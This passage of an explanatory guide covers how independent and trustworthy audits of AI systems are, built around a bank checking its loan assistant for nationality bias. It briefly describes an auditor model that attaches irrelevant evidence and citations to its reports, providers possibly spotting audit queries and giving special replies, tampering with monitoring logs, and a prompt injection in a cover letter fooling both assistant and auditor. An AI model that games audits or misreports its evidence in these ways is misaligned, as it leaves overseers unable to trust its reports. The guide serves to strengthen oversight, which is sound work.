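The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues present weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor. Re-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because factories could still choose whom to rehire. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings.

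### What the bank could copy

The bank can copy most of this on a small scale. It could shortlist three qualified vendors and let an outside body, such as a university laboratory, choose one at random. It could put a fixed fee in escrow before work begins, so that it cannot withhold the money if it dislikes the findings. That body would then repeat a random fifth of the tests, without telling the vendor in advance which ones.

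For a test on 600 pairs of applications, the laboratory would repeat 120. If the vendor had misreported 5% of the pairs, the chance that all 120 re-checks would miss the false results is about

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.2%

Re-checks are much weaker when there are only a few large tests. If the vendor ran 20 steering experiments and falsified one, repeating four at random would catch it only 20% of the time. The bank should have the laboratory repeat every experiment the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest.

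A bonus for accuracy is also possible, as long as the laboratory sets it by comparing the two sets of results and the amount does not depend on whether those results are good for the bank. The vendor's score in a blind trial on planted biases would be another fair basis for a bonus.

Other features of the Gujarat system are harder to reproduce. The engineers could repeat a reading because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. A laboratory can count flipped recommendations just as objectively, but it cannot re-check a feature's label this way because there is no accepted instrument for doing so. Re-checks also would not reveal that the vendor had skipped a test it should have run.

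Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, enough for random assignment to work. Interpretability vendors are far scarcer, and a shortlist of three might contain only one with the right skills. The factories cut their emissions because a regulator could fine them or close them down, but a model provider may face no such penalty if the bank's vendor finds a fault. A more truthful report therefore may not lead to a better model. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

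The trial's most useful lesson for a buyer is probably that rotation, certification and the threat of punishment did not keep auditors honest while the factories chose and paid them. If the model owner selected the vendor, the vendor's certificate should not reassure the bank much. A very low price is another warning sign, especially if it would not cover the staff time and computing the proposed tests require.

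### Five reviewers who count as fewer than two

The technical tie needs different tools, because neither a fixed fee nor random assignment stops two AI models from making the same mistake. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) adapt a method that engineers use for backup systems. Two pumps protect a reactor less well than expected if one flood can disable both. Likewise, an auditing agent adds little if it shares a blind spot with the model it audits. If a hidden instruction in an applicant's cover letter tricks the loan assistant, it may also trick an auditing agent from the same model family when that agent reads the letter.

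Take two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. If *p* is that miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same fault is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 1% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). With a correlation of 1, both miss 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

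A related formula converts a panel of similar reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones. The average of several independent opinions varies less as the panel grows, but correlated opinions tend to err together, so their average settles down more slowly. For *n* reviewers, the equivalent number is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as

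5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3 ≈ 1.7

independent reviewers. A hundred would count as 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than two. If a vendor advertises that five AI agents checked every finding, the bank should ask whether all five run on the same model.

Using models from different companies adds less independence than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, a correlation of roughly 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, not auditing models, so the correlation in audits could be higher or lower.

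The equivalent number also measures how much the panel's average opinion varies, not how many faults the panel will catch. Nine reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, and who are as correlated as the nine judges, would together miss 4.64% of faults if there are some that none of them can catch. They would miss only 0.94% if faults vary in difficulty instead. The correlation between pairs of reviewers is the same in both cases, so a vendor has to test three or more reviewers together to find out which case is closer to the truth.

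An interpretability audit can avoid part of this problem because many of its main measurements need no AI judgement. For example, a short script can count how many approvals turn into refusals when the auditor steers the assistant. Shared blind spots matter more when an agent labels features, chooses which to test or interprets the results. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, a human who repeats a check shares no AI components with the audited system, although people and models may still find the same cases hard.

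### Grades for an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three aspects of independence:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could tamper with the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The audited system itself |
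| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing a record before signing it |
| 3 | An outside party such as a regulator or insurer appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware or an equivalent proof |

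The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to corrupt only one part of the audit. A regulator's auditor with a perfect mandate still gets a 0 if it runs on the audited company's own model and relies on the system's self-reports.

In a typical vendor audit of the bank's fine-tuned assistant, the bank hires and pays a separate firm, so the audit earns a 2 for control. If the vendor will not disclose which AI model its agents use, the scheme allows no more than a 1 for shared components, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". The tests run on the bank's machines and produce ordinary logs that the bank's staff could edit, which earns another 1. The audit therefore gets a 1 overall. If the vendor's agents turn out to use the assistant's own model and tools, the grade drops to 0.

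The vendor could raise the grade to 2 while keeping the same client, but it would have to use a different model family and tools, and have an outside party keep digital fingerprints of signed logs so that later edits would show. A grade of 3 would also require someone other than the bank to appoint and pay the vendor. If the bank rents its assistant, it might claim a 3 for control because it is paying for an audit of a model it doesn't own. That would be generous, since the bank usually has no enforceable right of access and may want a clean result to keep using the assistant.

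Evidence can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. For example, a vendor could cut every application off after 128 tokens and sign the results on secure hardware. Nobody could tamper with the results, but they would cover only the beginning of each application. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to state, for every important record, whether the measurement finished, which cases it covers, and what they left out and why.

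They also estimate what different set-ups would achieve, using an imaginary AI agent that checks purchases and invoices. The agent can fail in four ways, for example by overlooking a duplicate invoice or because an operator rewrites its log. The last column shows the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault the agent missed, for whichever of the four is hardest to catch:

| Auditor and evidence | Three grades | Overall grade | Worst-case detection |
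|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different AI and fixed rules, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, different AI and fixed rules, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different AI and fixed rules, secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

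These figures suggest that an internal team with different technology can be far more useful than an outside firm that shares the audited system's blind spots. But Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind the figures rather than measuring them. For example, they assume that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses are shared, and that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, compared with 90% for an outside firm. If the fixed rules help only with the faults they were written for, the internal team's 51.6% falls to 30.6%. It still ranks above the outside firm, but by less.

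The table also shows a weakness in the overall grade. Two set-ups earn a 1, yet one catches about half of the hardest faults and the other catches none. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three grades. Nobody has shown that a 2 for control is equivalent to a 2 for evidence, so the lowest grade is best used to identify the weakest part of the audit. The scheme is meant for agents that act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a system that scores applications for a person to decide would need only a conventional model audit. The bank should still apply the grades if the vendor's own auditors are AI agents, because the scheme covers those too.

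### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Relying parties can take the ties into account | The ties themselves |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff cannot move directly between auditor and audited company | Shareholdings and the hope of future business |
| Payment by an insurer or a common fund | The model owner cannot reward or punish the auditor through its fee | The owner's control over access |
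| A body that inspects auditors | Careless or dishonest auditors risk losing their licence | The inspectors' own need for access and expertise |

Disclosure is the only remedy in the table that the bank can obtain immediately and at almost no cost. The AEF-1 standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, already requires auditors to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Disclosure helps most when the reader can act on it. A supervisor who learns that the vendor has sold the bank $1 million of engineering work can ask for a second opinion, but a rejected loan applicant can do very little with that information.

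Cooling-off periods suit large professions better than small ones. If every former employee of a frontier developer had to wait two years before auditing it, few people with the right skills might be left. Brundage and colleagues propose letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without such ties. They warn that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings might help, since signatures have improved results in financial auditing.

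Changing who pays goes further, because it removes the owner's power to reward a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, funds run by regulators, industry-wide levies and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, but they do not recommend one because evidence on them is limited. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence from credit ratings, where a study compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

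Insurers have a direct interest in an accurate estimate of the risks they cover, but that interest may not extend to everyone the assistant harms. An applicant who is wrongly refused and never complains costs the insurer nothing, so an insurer might pay to test for problems likely to lead to lawsuits and neglect a bias that nobody has noticed. A fund run by a regulator or by several banks could pay for a broader audit. If ten banks rent the same model, each could pay a tenth of the cost of one audit, and no single bank could threaten to take its business elsewhere. All ten might still prefer a favorable result, and the fund would still need the provider's permission to examine the model's internals.

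An inspection body would check the auditors. After the Enron scandal, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that sets standards, inspects audits, and can fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. For example, it would give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. They propose funding the body from several sources and giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries a significant share of board seats, so that neither industry could control it.

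The inspectors would also have to examine the auditors' tools. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the country's six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality. If experienced accounting firms have this gap, a young interpretability vendor may well have it too.

None of the remedies in the table guarantees access. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes an earlier plan by the researcher Deb Raji in which an oversight board would certify auditors and a regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, would give them access to company data. These auditors would have no contract with the company they examine and would often represent the people an algorithm affects. They would not have to please the model owner to get more work or future access to models. However, the plan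 requires new law and a regulator willing to use its powers to grant access.

### Evaluators inside the company and auditors outside it

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Goyal, Cen and Ho see a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with a great deal of access and a larger number of outside auditors with less access but more independence. They think embedding is appealing despite its drawbacks because access can matter so much to an audit's success.

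The right choice of auditor depends on the claim. In their simulations, access added little to a fairness estimate, so a distant auditor would be enough for the bank's claim about recommendations. Detecting lies benefits more from access, and a steering experiment is impossible without it. For those tests, someone has to work with the provider's consent, on its premises or through a secure connection.

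An embedded evaluator has nearly all the ties described above. The company chooses it, decides how long it stays, and can decline to invite it back. Close contact may also affect its judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat trial shows that better incentives can make auditors more truthful, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. Apollo Research is due to spend four months on its assessment at OpenAI, which gives its staff far more time to adopt the company's view of what is normal.

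Deep access also does not make the evidence trustworthy, because an evaluator that can read every internal log still has to trust that the company has not altered them. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, such logs get a 1 for evidence, however many the evaluator can see. Embedded evaluators would get at most a 2 for control if the developer selects and pays them. A remote auditor that sends its own queries has its own record of the answers, though the provider may have recognised the queries and given special replies.

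The two kinds of auditor can check each other. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds that a nationality signal in the provider's model makes it refuse some applications it would otherwise approve. The evaluator can publish the kinds of application affected without revealing anything about the weights, and a distant auditor can use the bank's ordinary account to test whether the model refuses them. If it does, readers don't have to take the embedded evaluator's word that the problem exists. A distant auditor could also find a strange pattern in the model's answers and ask the embedded evaluator to look for its cause.

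This works less well when the embedded evaluator reports that it found no signal, because the distant auditor then has nothing specific to test. The relying party needs other reasons to believe the report, such as the evaluator's score in a blind trial and a right to publish that the company cannot veto.

### Independence rules in law and standards

Illinois has the most specific rules. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's law is unique in requiring an independent audit of large frontier developers, though it otherwise generally follows the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, covers all developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but requires audits only of those with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 at the earliest,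 each of these must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's duties on safety frameworks and transparency.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire when the duty begins, it presumably could not use Goodfire for this audit. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The report must name everyone involved in the audit, list their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor managed them. The lead auditor must sign it.

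The developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions include no cooling-off period, no limit on repeat business and no express ban on selling other services. A court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest, but the wording is unclear on this point. Audits under the Act would score 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

The Act does not expressly require anyone to inspect a model's internals. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. An auditor might argue that it needs access to activations to check a particular safety claim. But it could complete the audit by reviewing documents and internal controls, and the developer may insist that the auditor review them on its premises without taking copies.

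California's AB 1405 would not cover an audit that the bank commissions voluntarily, so the bank should not assume that the bill's rules protect it. If the bank operates in California, it should have a lawyer check the final wording of AB 1405 and SB 813 for rules on conflicts of interest, and write any protection it wants into its own contract.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta is among the companies that had not signed by January 2026. The bank should ask to see which tests the evaluators ran, because a developer's signature is not evidence that an evaluator has examined its model's internals.

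ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, the policies and processes a company uses to manage its AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that it covers the certifier's impartiality but not whether the certifier's AI tools share components with the audited system or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Because certification concerns how the company is run, a provider could hold a valid certificate while its model contains a nationality signal that no auditor has looked for.

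## Writing the report and stating how much assurance it gives

The bank's supervisor will probably have to judge the audit from the report alone, without meeting the vendor or seeing the model's activations. The report must therefore include the facts that weaken its conclusion as well as those that support it.

### What goes into the report

The report starts with the claim, in the words the parties agreed before testing, and the criteria for meeting it. Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international assurance standard, criteria that are unsuitable for a strong conclusion are also unsuitable for a weak one. The vendor therefore can't make a claim like "the assistant is fair" acceptable by expressing less confidence in it. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the report must warn that the results may not be suitable for other purposes. For example, the bank chose its 0.5% limit as a matter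 of policy, and a supervisor might want a lower one.

The report then identifies the model by its instructions, the filters around it, the dates of testing and the hash of its weights. If the bank rents the assistant and has no hash, the report should give the provider's version name and say that the vendor could not confirm it.

The section on access lists what the vendor asked for, what it received and what the owner refused, with the owner's reasons. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who lacks evidence that could matter must either qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an unfavourable inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

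The methods section should let another team repeat the main steps, so it needs the settings, the controls and a log of what the vendor tried. Brundage and colleagues would exempt techniques unique to the auditor from disclosure, and that exemption could cover most of what a vendor does. The bank can ask the vendor to name anything it withholds and show it to a second auditor in confidence. Each important measurement also needs the statement of coverage that Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for. Under their proposal, a record without this statement cannot support a conclusion about anything beyond what the vendor observed. They cite a register of 3,413 public addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because the software might have read only part of the response. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading exactly at its size limit.

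The report next gives the detection and false-alarm rates from the blind trial, with their confidence intervals and a description of the planted problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want the two rates shown side by side, because a method that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. The report then lists the findings, each with its grade of evidence.

The report should present failed tests alongside the findings, including experiments that crashed, gave no clear answer or contradicted the conclusion. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to record how they dealt with information that conflicts with their conclusion on a significant matter, but only in their working papers. An interpretability vendor should include this record in the report itself, because readers have no established practice to rely on.

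The vendor then updates its declaration of conflicts of interest to the date of signing. It marks each redaction and states who asked for it and whether it affects the conclusion. Last, it lists the events that end the report's validity. The vendor then signs the report, with a date no earlier than the day it obtained its last evidence.

### How this compares with an audit card

*Audit Cards* proposes a standard format, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, for reporting the context of any AI evaluation. A card covers six features and gives the auditor's justifications, assumptions and limitations for each. The researchers also scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 for how thoroughly they covered each feature, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive).

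| Feature of an audit card | Matching items in the interpretability report | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors evaluated | Claim, model version, events that end validity | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Methods | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | Redactions and who receives which version | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors are | None, apart from past employers in the conflicts declaration | 0.75 |
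| Access and resources | Access granted and refused | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Conflicts of interest and contract terms | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on the facts a relying party most needs to judge independence. Only 3 of the 20 described how the company had selected auditors or what conflicts they had, and those mostly described contracts with people hired to provide human comparison scores. Seven described the auditors' access or resources. None stated what would make its results obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report that stated it had no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that feature. Some recent reports disclose much more, including METR's accounts of its terms with Anthropic and OpenAI.

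An audit card should also include the auditors' expertise, the time and computing they had, a summary for non-technical readers and a way to submit corrections, which are missing from the list above. The bank should add all of them, because a supervisor cannot otherwise tell whether the vendor had anyone who understood lending. The card has no separate feature for detection rates, graded findings or failed tests, because it leaves the details of each method to other guides. An interpretability report needs all three because readers cannot easily judge an unfamiliar method for themselves.

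The bank should write these requirements into the contract. Of the 21 governance frameworks the researchers checked, only eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two about access and resources.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance by the remaining risk that the practitioner's conclusion is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the rate is below 0.5%." For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material error. The *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), from the IAASB, the board that writes these standards, explains that a full audit of company accounts gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance.

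A practitioner giving limited assurance may examine fewer items, rely more on questioning staff and look for broad trends instead of precise errors. The level of assurance can range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Because that range is wide, the report must summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

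The standard says that a practitioner cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. A vendor with blind-trial results can do slightly better, but a 60% detection rate is not "60% assurance", because the assurance a clean result gives also depends on how likely a problem was before the audit.

One report can give different levels of assurance for different conclusions. This suits the bank, because the vendor can count changed recommendations directly but has much weaker tools for ruling out a hidden mechanism. Given the detection rates in published trials, the vendor would struggle today to defend reasonable assurance that a model has no internal nationality signal. It could more realistically give a positive opinion on the effect of one specified intervention, if it tests enough cases.

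The practitioner must modify its conclusion if evidence is missing or the claim is wrong. A qualified conclusion holds "except for" a stated matter. The conclusion is adverse if the error affects the whole subject. If so much evidence is missing that an exception would not be enough, the practitioner disclaims, meaning it gives no conclusion.

The standard's detailed rules are for engagements in which someone else has measured the subject and the practitioner checks the result. An interpretability vendor usually makes the measurements itself. The standard allows this, but the vendor should adapt the rules accordingly. A vendor outside the accounting profession must also follow quality-control and ethical requirements at least as demanding as the accountants' own, and name them in the report.

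An accounting firm could sign the report instead and use the vendor as its expert. If the report mentions the vendor, it must not imply that the firm is any less responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 to reflect new ethical rules on using outside experts. The amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so a bank that chooses this arrangement should check which version its contract names.

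### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for audits of frontier developers. Higher levels depend less on what the company says about itself:

| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, some private documents and key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
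| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
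| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

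AAL-3 includes "comprehensive interpretability research", but it also requires access to every model, years of monitoring and payment from someone other than the audited company. A four-week study of one model's internals, even with full access to its weights, is closer to AAL-1, and AAL-1 applies only if the vendor has also reviewed documents and spoken to key staff. A vendor that has only examined activations should describe its work without claiming a level.

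"Limited assurance" also means different things under ISAE 3000 and at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A report that uses the phrase should therefore specify which definition it uses.

### Why one model cannot vouch for a company

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or company by one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen, and each has an equivalent at the bank:

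- The vendor audits the best-behaved model. The bank may have one assistant for personal loans and a less carefully tested one for mortgages.
- The settings change. The weights stay the same, but someone adds a search tool that brings an applicant's country of birth into the prompt.
- Safe parts combine badly. The assistant may ignore nationality but accept a fraud score from another program that penalises transfers abroad.
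- The vendor checks the wrong boundary. A thorough study of the activations cannot show whether a thief could copy the weights or an employee could secretly replace them.

None of these would make the vendor's finding about the model false. But it would be an error to state the finding as a conclusion about the bank, because the evidence supports it only for one model. To draw conclusions about the bank's lending as a whole, the auditor would also have to test the complete system, follow applications through to the final decision and interview the people who can override that decision.

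### When internal evidence makes a report worse

An auditor can write a report with all the right headings and still misuse the evidence. Yoo tested this with 60 passages from 11 policy documents, including the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. For each passage, a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote a short audit report identifying the main issues and obligations, with citations. Yoo kept the passage, instructions and auditor the same and changed only the evidence supplied with them.

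The auditor model wrote 600 reports across ten conditions. In one condition it received only the passage, and in another it also received text-based evidence, such as key sentences. Five conditions supplied the output of a single interpretability tool, or a variant of one, applied to Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage. The other three supplied the internal tools' combined output, that combination plus the text-based evidence, and a combination from a different passage. Yoo did not tell the auditor model about the mismatch.

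Five reviewers wrote reference answers before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports from the four main conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. Grounding measures how well a report ties its claims to the words of the passage. Misuse is the only score where lower is better.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
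| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Text-based and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Replacing text-based evidence with internal evidence raised the average number of citations per report from 3.87 to 10.13, but grounding fell in 53 of the 60 cases. When the evidence came from the wrong passage, the model still averaged 9.65 citations per report, so a client who took a long list of citations as a sign of careful work would be misled. The misuse scores are less surprising than they look, because internal evidence can't be misused in a report that contains none.

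The auditor model seems to have cited evidence more often when it was easy to read. It cited 93.2% of the sparse-autoencoder entries but only 3.1% of the steering entries. The autoencoder entries had labels such as "transparency" and "accountability", which sound relevant to almost any policy. The model cited 95.9% of the autoencoder entries even when the evidence came from the wrong passage.

In that last condition, all 60 reports had the worst possible score for misuse, but 39 still scored at least 4 for correctness, so a reader who checked only their conclusions would have missed the problem. The model could read the passage, so it often reached a correct answer and then attached irrelevant evidence to it. One report, for example, correctly described a duty of confidentiality but cited evidence about transparency from another passage. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

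Packages that combined text-based and internal evidence look promising, as they were more useful than text alone in 17 cases and less useful in 3. But they contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 in the text-only packages, so the improvement may come from having more material.

The experiment has other limits. Both models were small, and a stronger one might notice the mismatch. The task was to interpret a policy text that contained the answer, whereas the bank's vendor has no such text to check its findings against. In a check on 20 cases, two reviewers gave the same score for correctness only 48% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For misuse, kappa was 0.88, so that part of the result is more reliable. Yoo did not test whether people would make the same mistakes.

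### A swap test for readers

Before accepting a report, the bank can request a check based on Yoo's mismatched evidence, in which irrelevant evidence replaces the real evidence. If a conclusion stays the same, the real evidence was not supporting it.

1. Someone outside the audit team copies the evidence file and replaces the internal results with results from an unrelated model, such as one that sorts holiday requests. The format and the number of entries stay the same.
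2. A writer who has seen neither file drafts a conclusion from each without knowing which is real. The writer can be a person or a fresh copy of the AI agent that the vendor uses to write reports.
3. The bank compares the two drafts.

Ideally, the writer rejects the false file as irrelevant. If both drafts reach the same conclusion, the internal evidence added nothing. That conclusion may still be right, because the paired applications support it, but the vendor should remove any suggestion that it comes from looking inside the model. If the writer draws a confident new conclusion from the false file, the bank has reason to doubt the rest of the report too.

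One successful swap is weak evidence. A writer who overlooks one false file in ten would catch 29 in a row with a probability of only

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05

so 29 catches without a miss would be reasonable evidence of a lower error rate. This is practical for an AI agent but tedious for a person.

A supervisor with only the finished report can try a cruder version of this check. It can take a sentence that relies on the feature "foreign passport", change the label to "end of paragraph" and see whether the argument still seems to hold. If it does, the argument didn't depend on what the label said. Neither version of the check can show that the evidence is true, since a careful writer can accurately report the output of a faulty tool.

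### Two conclusions for the bank

Suppose the bank has fine-tuned an open-weight model, the vendor has finished its tests and the bank's marketing department would like a short statement. The results here are invented. An overstated conclusion might read:

> We examined the loan assistant's internal reasoning and confirmed that it does not use nationality. None of its 16,000 internal features showed bias. The bank's lending is fair, and customers and regulators can rely on this result.

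A defensible version is longer:

> We randomly selected 600 of the online personal-loan applications that the bank received from January to June 2026. Changing the applicant's nationality and the 14 related details in Annex A changed none of the assistant's recommendations. In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, such changes would alter fewer than 0.5% of recommendations on the bank's personal-loan applications in that period, except for the possible effect of the 8% that arrived on paper, which the bank could not supply. We also took the average difference between the assistant's internal activations for foreign and domestic applicants and added it, at its natural size, at layer 24. This turned 3 of 400 approvals into refusals, compared with 2 for control directions. This work was less extensive than reasonable assurance requires, so it gives substantially less assurance. Based on it,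 nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the excess over the controls is above 1% of approvals. In a blind trial, our internal tests found 12 of 20 planted biases and raised false alarms on 2 of 20 sound models. These conclusions are for the bank and its supervisor and cover the weights, instructions and filters in Annex B. They lapse if any of these components changes, and on 30 June 2027 at the latest.

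The defensible version replaces "does not use nationality" with two measurements, because the phrase can refer to the assistant's recommendations or to its internals. It also gives limits on the effect instead of claiming there is none, which no finite test could show. It replaces "internal reasoning" with a specific change at a specific layer, because the vendor measured the effect of an intervention rather than reading the assistant's thoughts.

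The report no longer mentions the 16,000 features, because a sparse autoencoder can miss a signal that affects decisions. It instead gives the supervisor the result of the blind trial, in which the vendor's internal tests missed eight of the 20 planted biases.

The evidence supports different levels of assurance for the two findings. With no changes in 600 applications, a true rate of 0.5% or more is unlikely. The steering experiment found a difference of only one refusal in 400, or 0.25%, but the sample is too small to rule out an excess above 1%, so a positive opinion would be too strong.

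The exception for paper applications could change the answer. If one paper application in ten gave a different recommendation when nationality changed, the rate across all applications would be at least

0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%

which is over the bank's limit even if every online application passed. If most foreign applicants applied on paper, the gap might be serious enough for the vendor to give no conclusion on recommendations at all.

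"The bank's lending is fair" is an abstraction error, because the vendor tested neither the loan officers nor the rest of the system. The final paragraph also limits reliance on the result to named readers and sets an expiry date. The marketing department will still prefer the shorter version, so the contract can require the vendor to approve any public summary. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that the auditor confirm that a company's published summary is fair.

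### When the report lapses

The finding remains true of the applications from January to June 2026, but it can stop being a reason to expect the same behaviour from the assistant in the future.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a report lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status pending a review if any of them changes materially. They note that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count. *Audit Cards* suggests substantial fine-tuning as one trigger, but the number of altered weights is a poor measure of how substantial the fine-tuning is, because Tripathy and Buckmann made a model biased by training a tiny fraction of its parameters. For the bank, any change to the weights should suspend both conclusions until someone has tested the new version.

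| Event | What lapses | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new base model | Both conclusions | New pairs of applications, a newly calculated average difference and a repeat of the steering experiment |
| New instructions, filters or tools | Both conclusions, since these can change the activations as well as the answers | The same tests on the complete system |
| A new loan product or a different mix of applicants | The use of either conclusion for the new group | A fresh sample from that group |
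| A fault in the vendor's steering software | The conclusion about internals | A repeat with corrected software |

After the bank fine-tunes the assistant, the vendor should draw new applications instead of reusing the original 600, in case the bank has trained it on them. The blind-trial rates may also need updating if the new model differs greatly from the one in the trial.

A retest can be smaller than a full audit. The vendor can leave scripts that check the hash of the weights every night and run a new set of 600 pairs after each update. Automatic checks suit the parts of a system that change fastest. Brundage and colleagues recommend a review after major events such as a release, and a periodic deep assessment, perhaps once a year, for matters that change more slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. They also warn auditors against overreacting to changes. The bank might agree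 in advance that after an urgent security fix the report will be marked "suspended" for two weeks while the tests run, so that nobody has an incentive to delay the fix.

If the bank rents the assistant, it can rerun the audit's fixed set of comparison applications every week to check for unannounced changes. The contract should require the provider to give notice of updates, and the report's expiry date limits the damage if the provider fails to do so.

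Relying parties need to hear about changes too. An insurer might still have a copy of the March report when the bank retrains the assistant in May. The vendor can record each change on a status page and print that page's address on the first page of the report, so that the insurer can check whether the conclusions are current, suspended or withdrawn.
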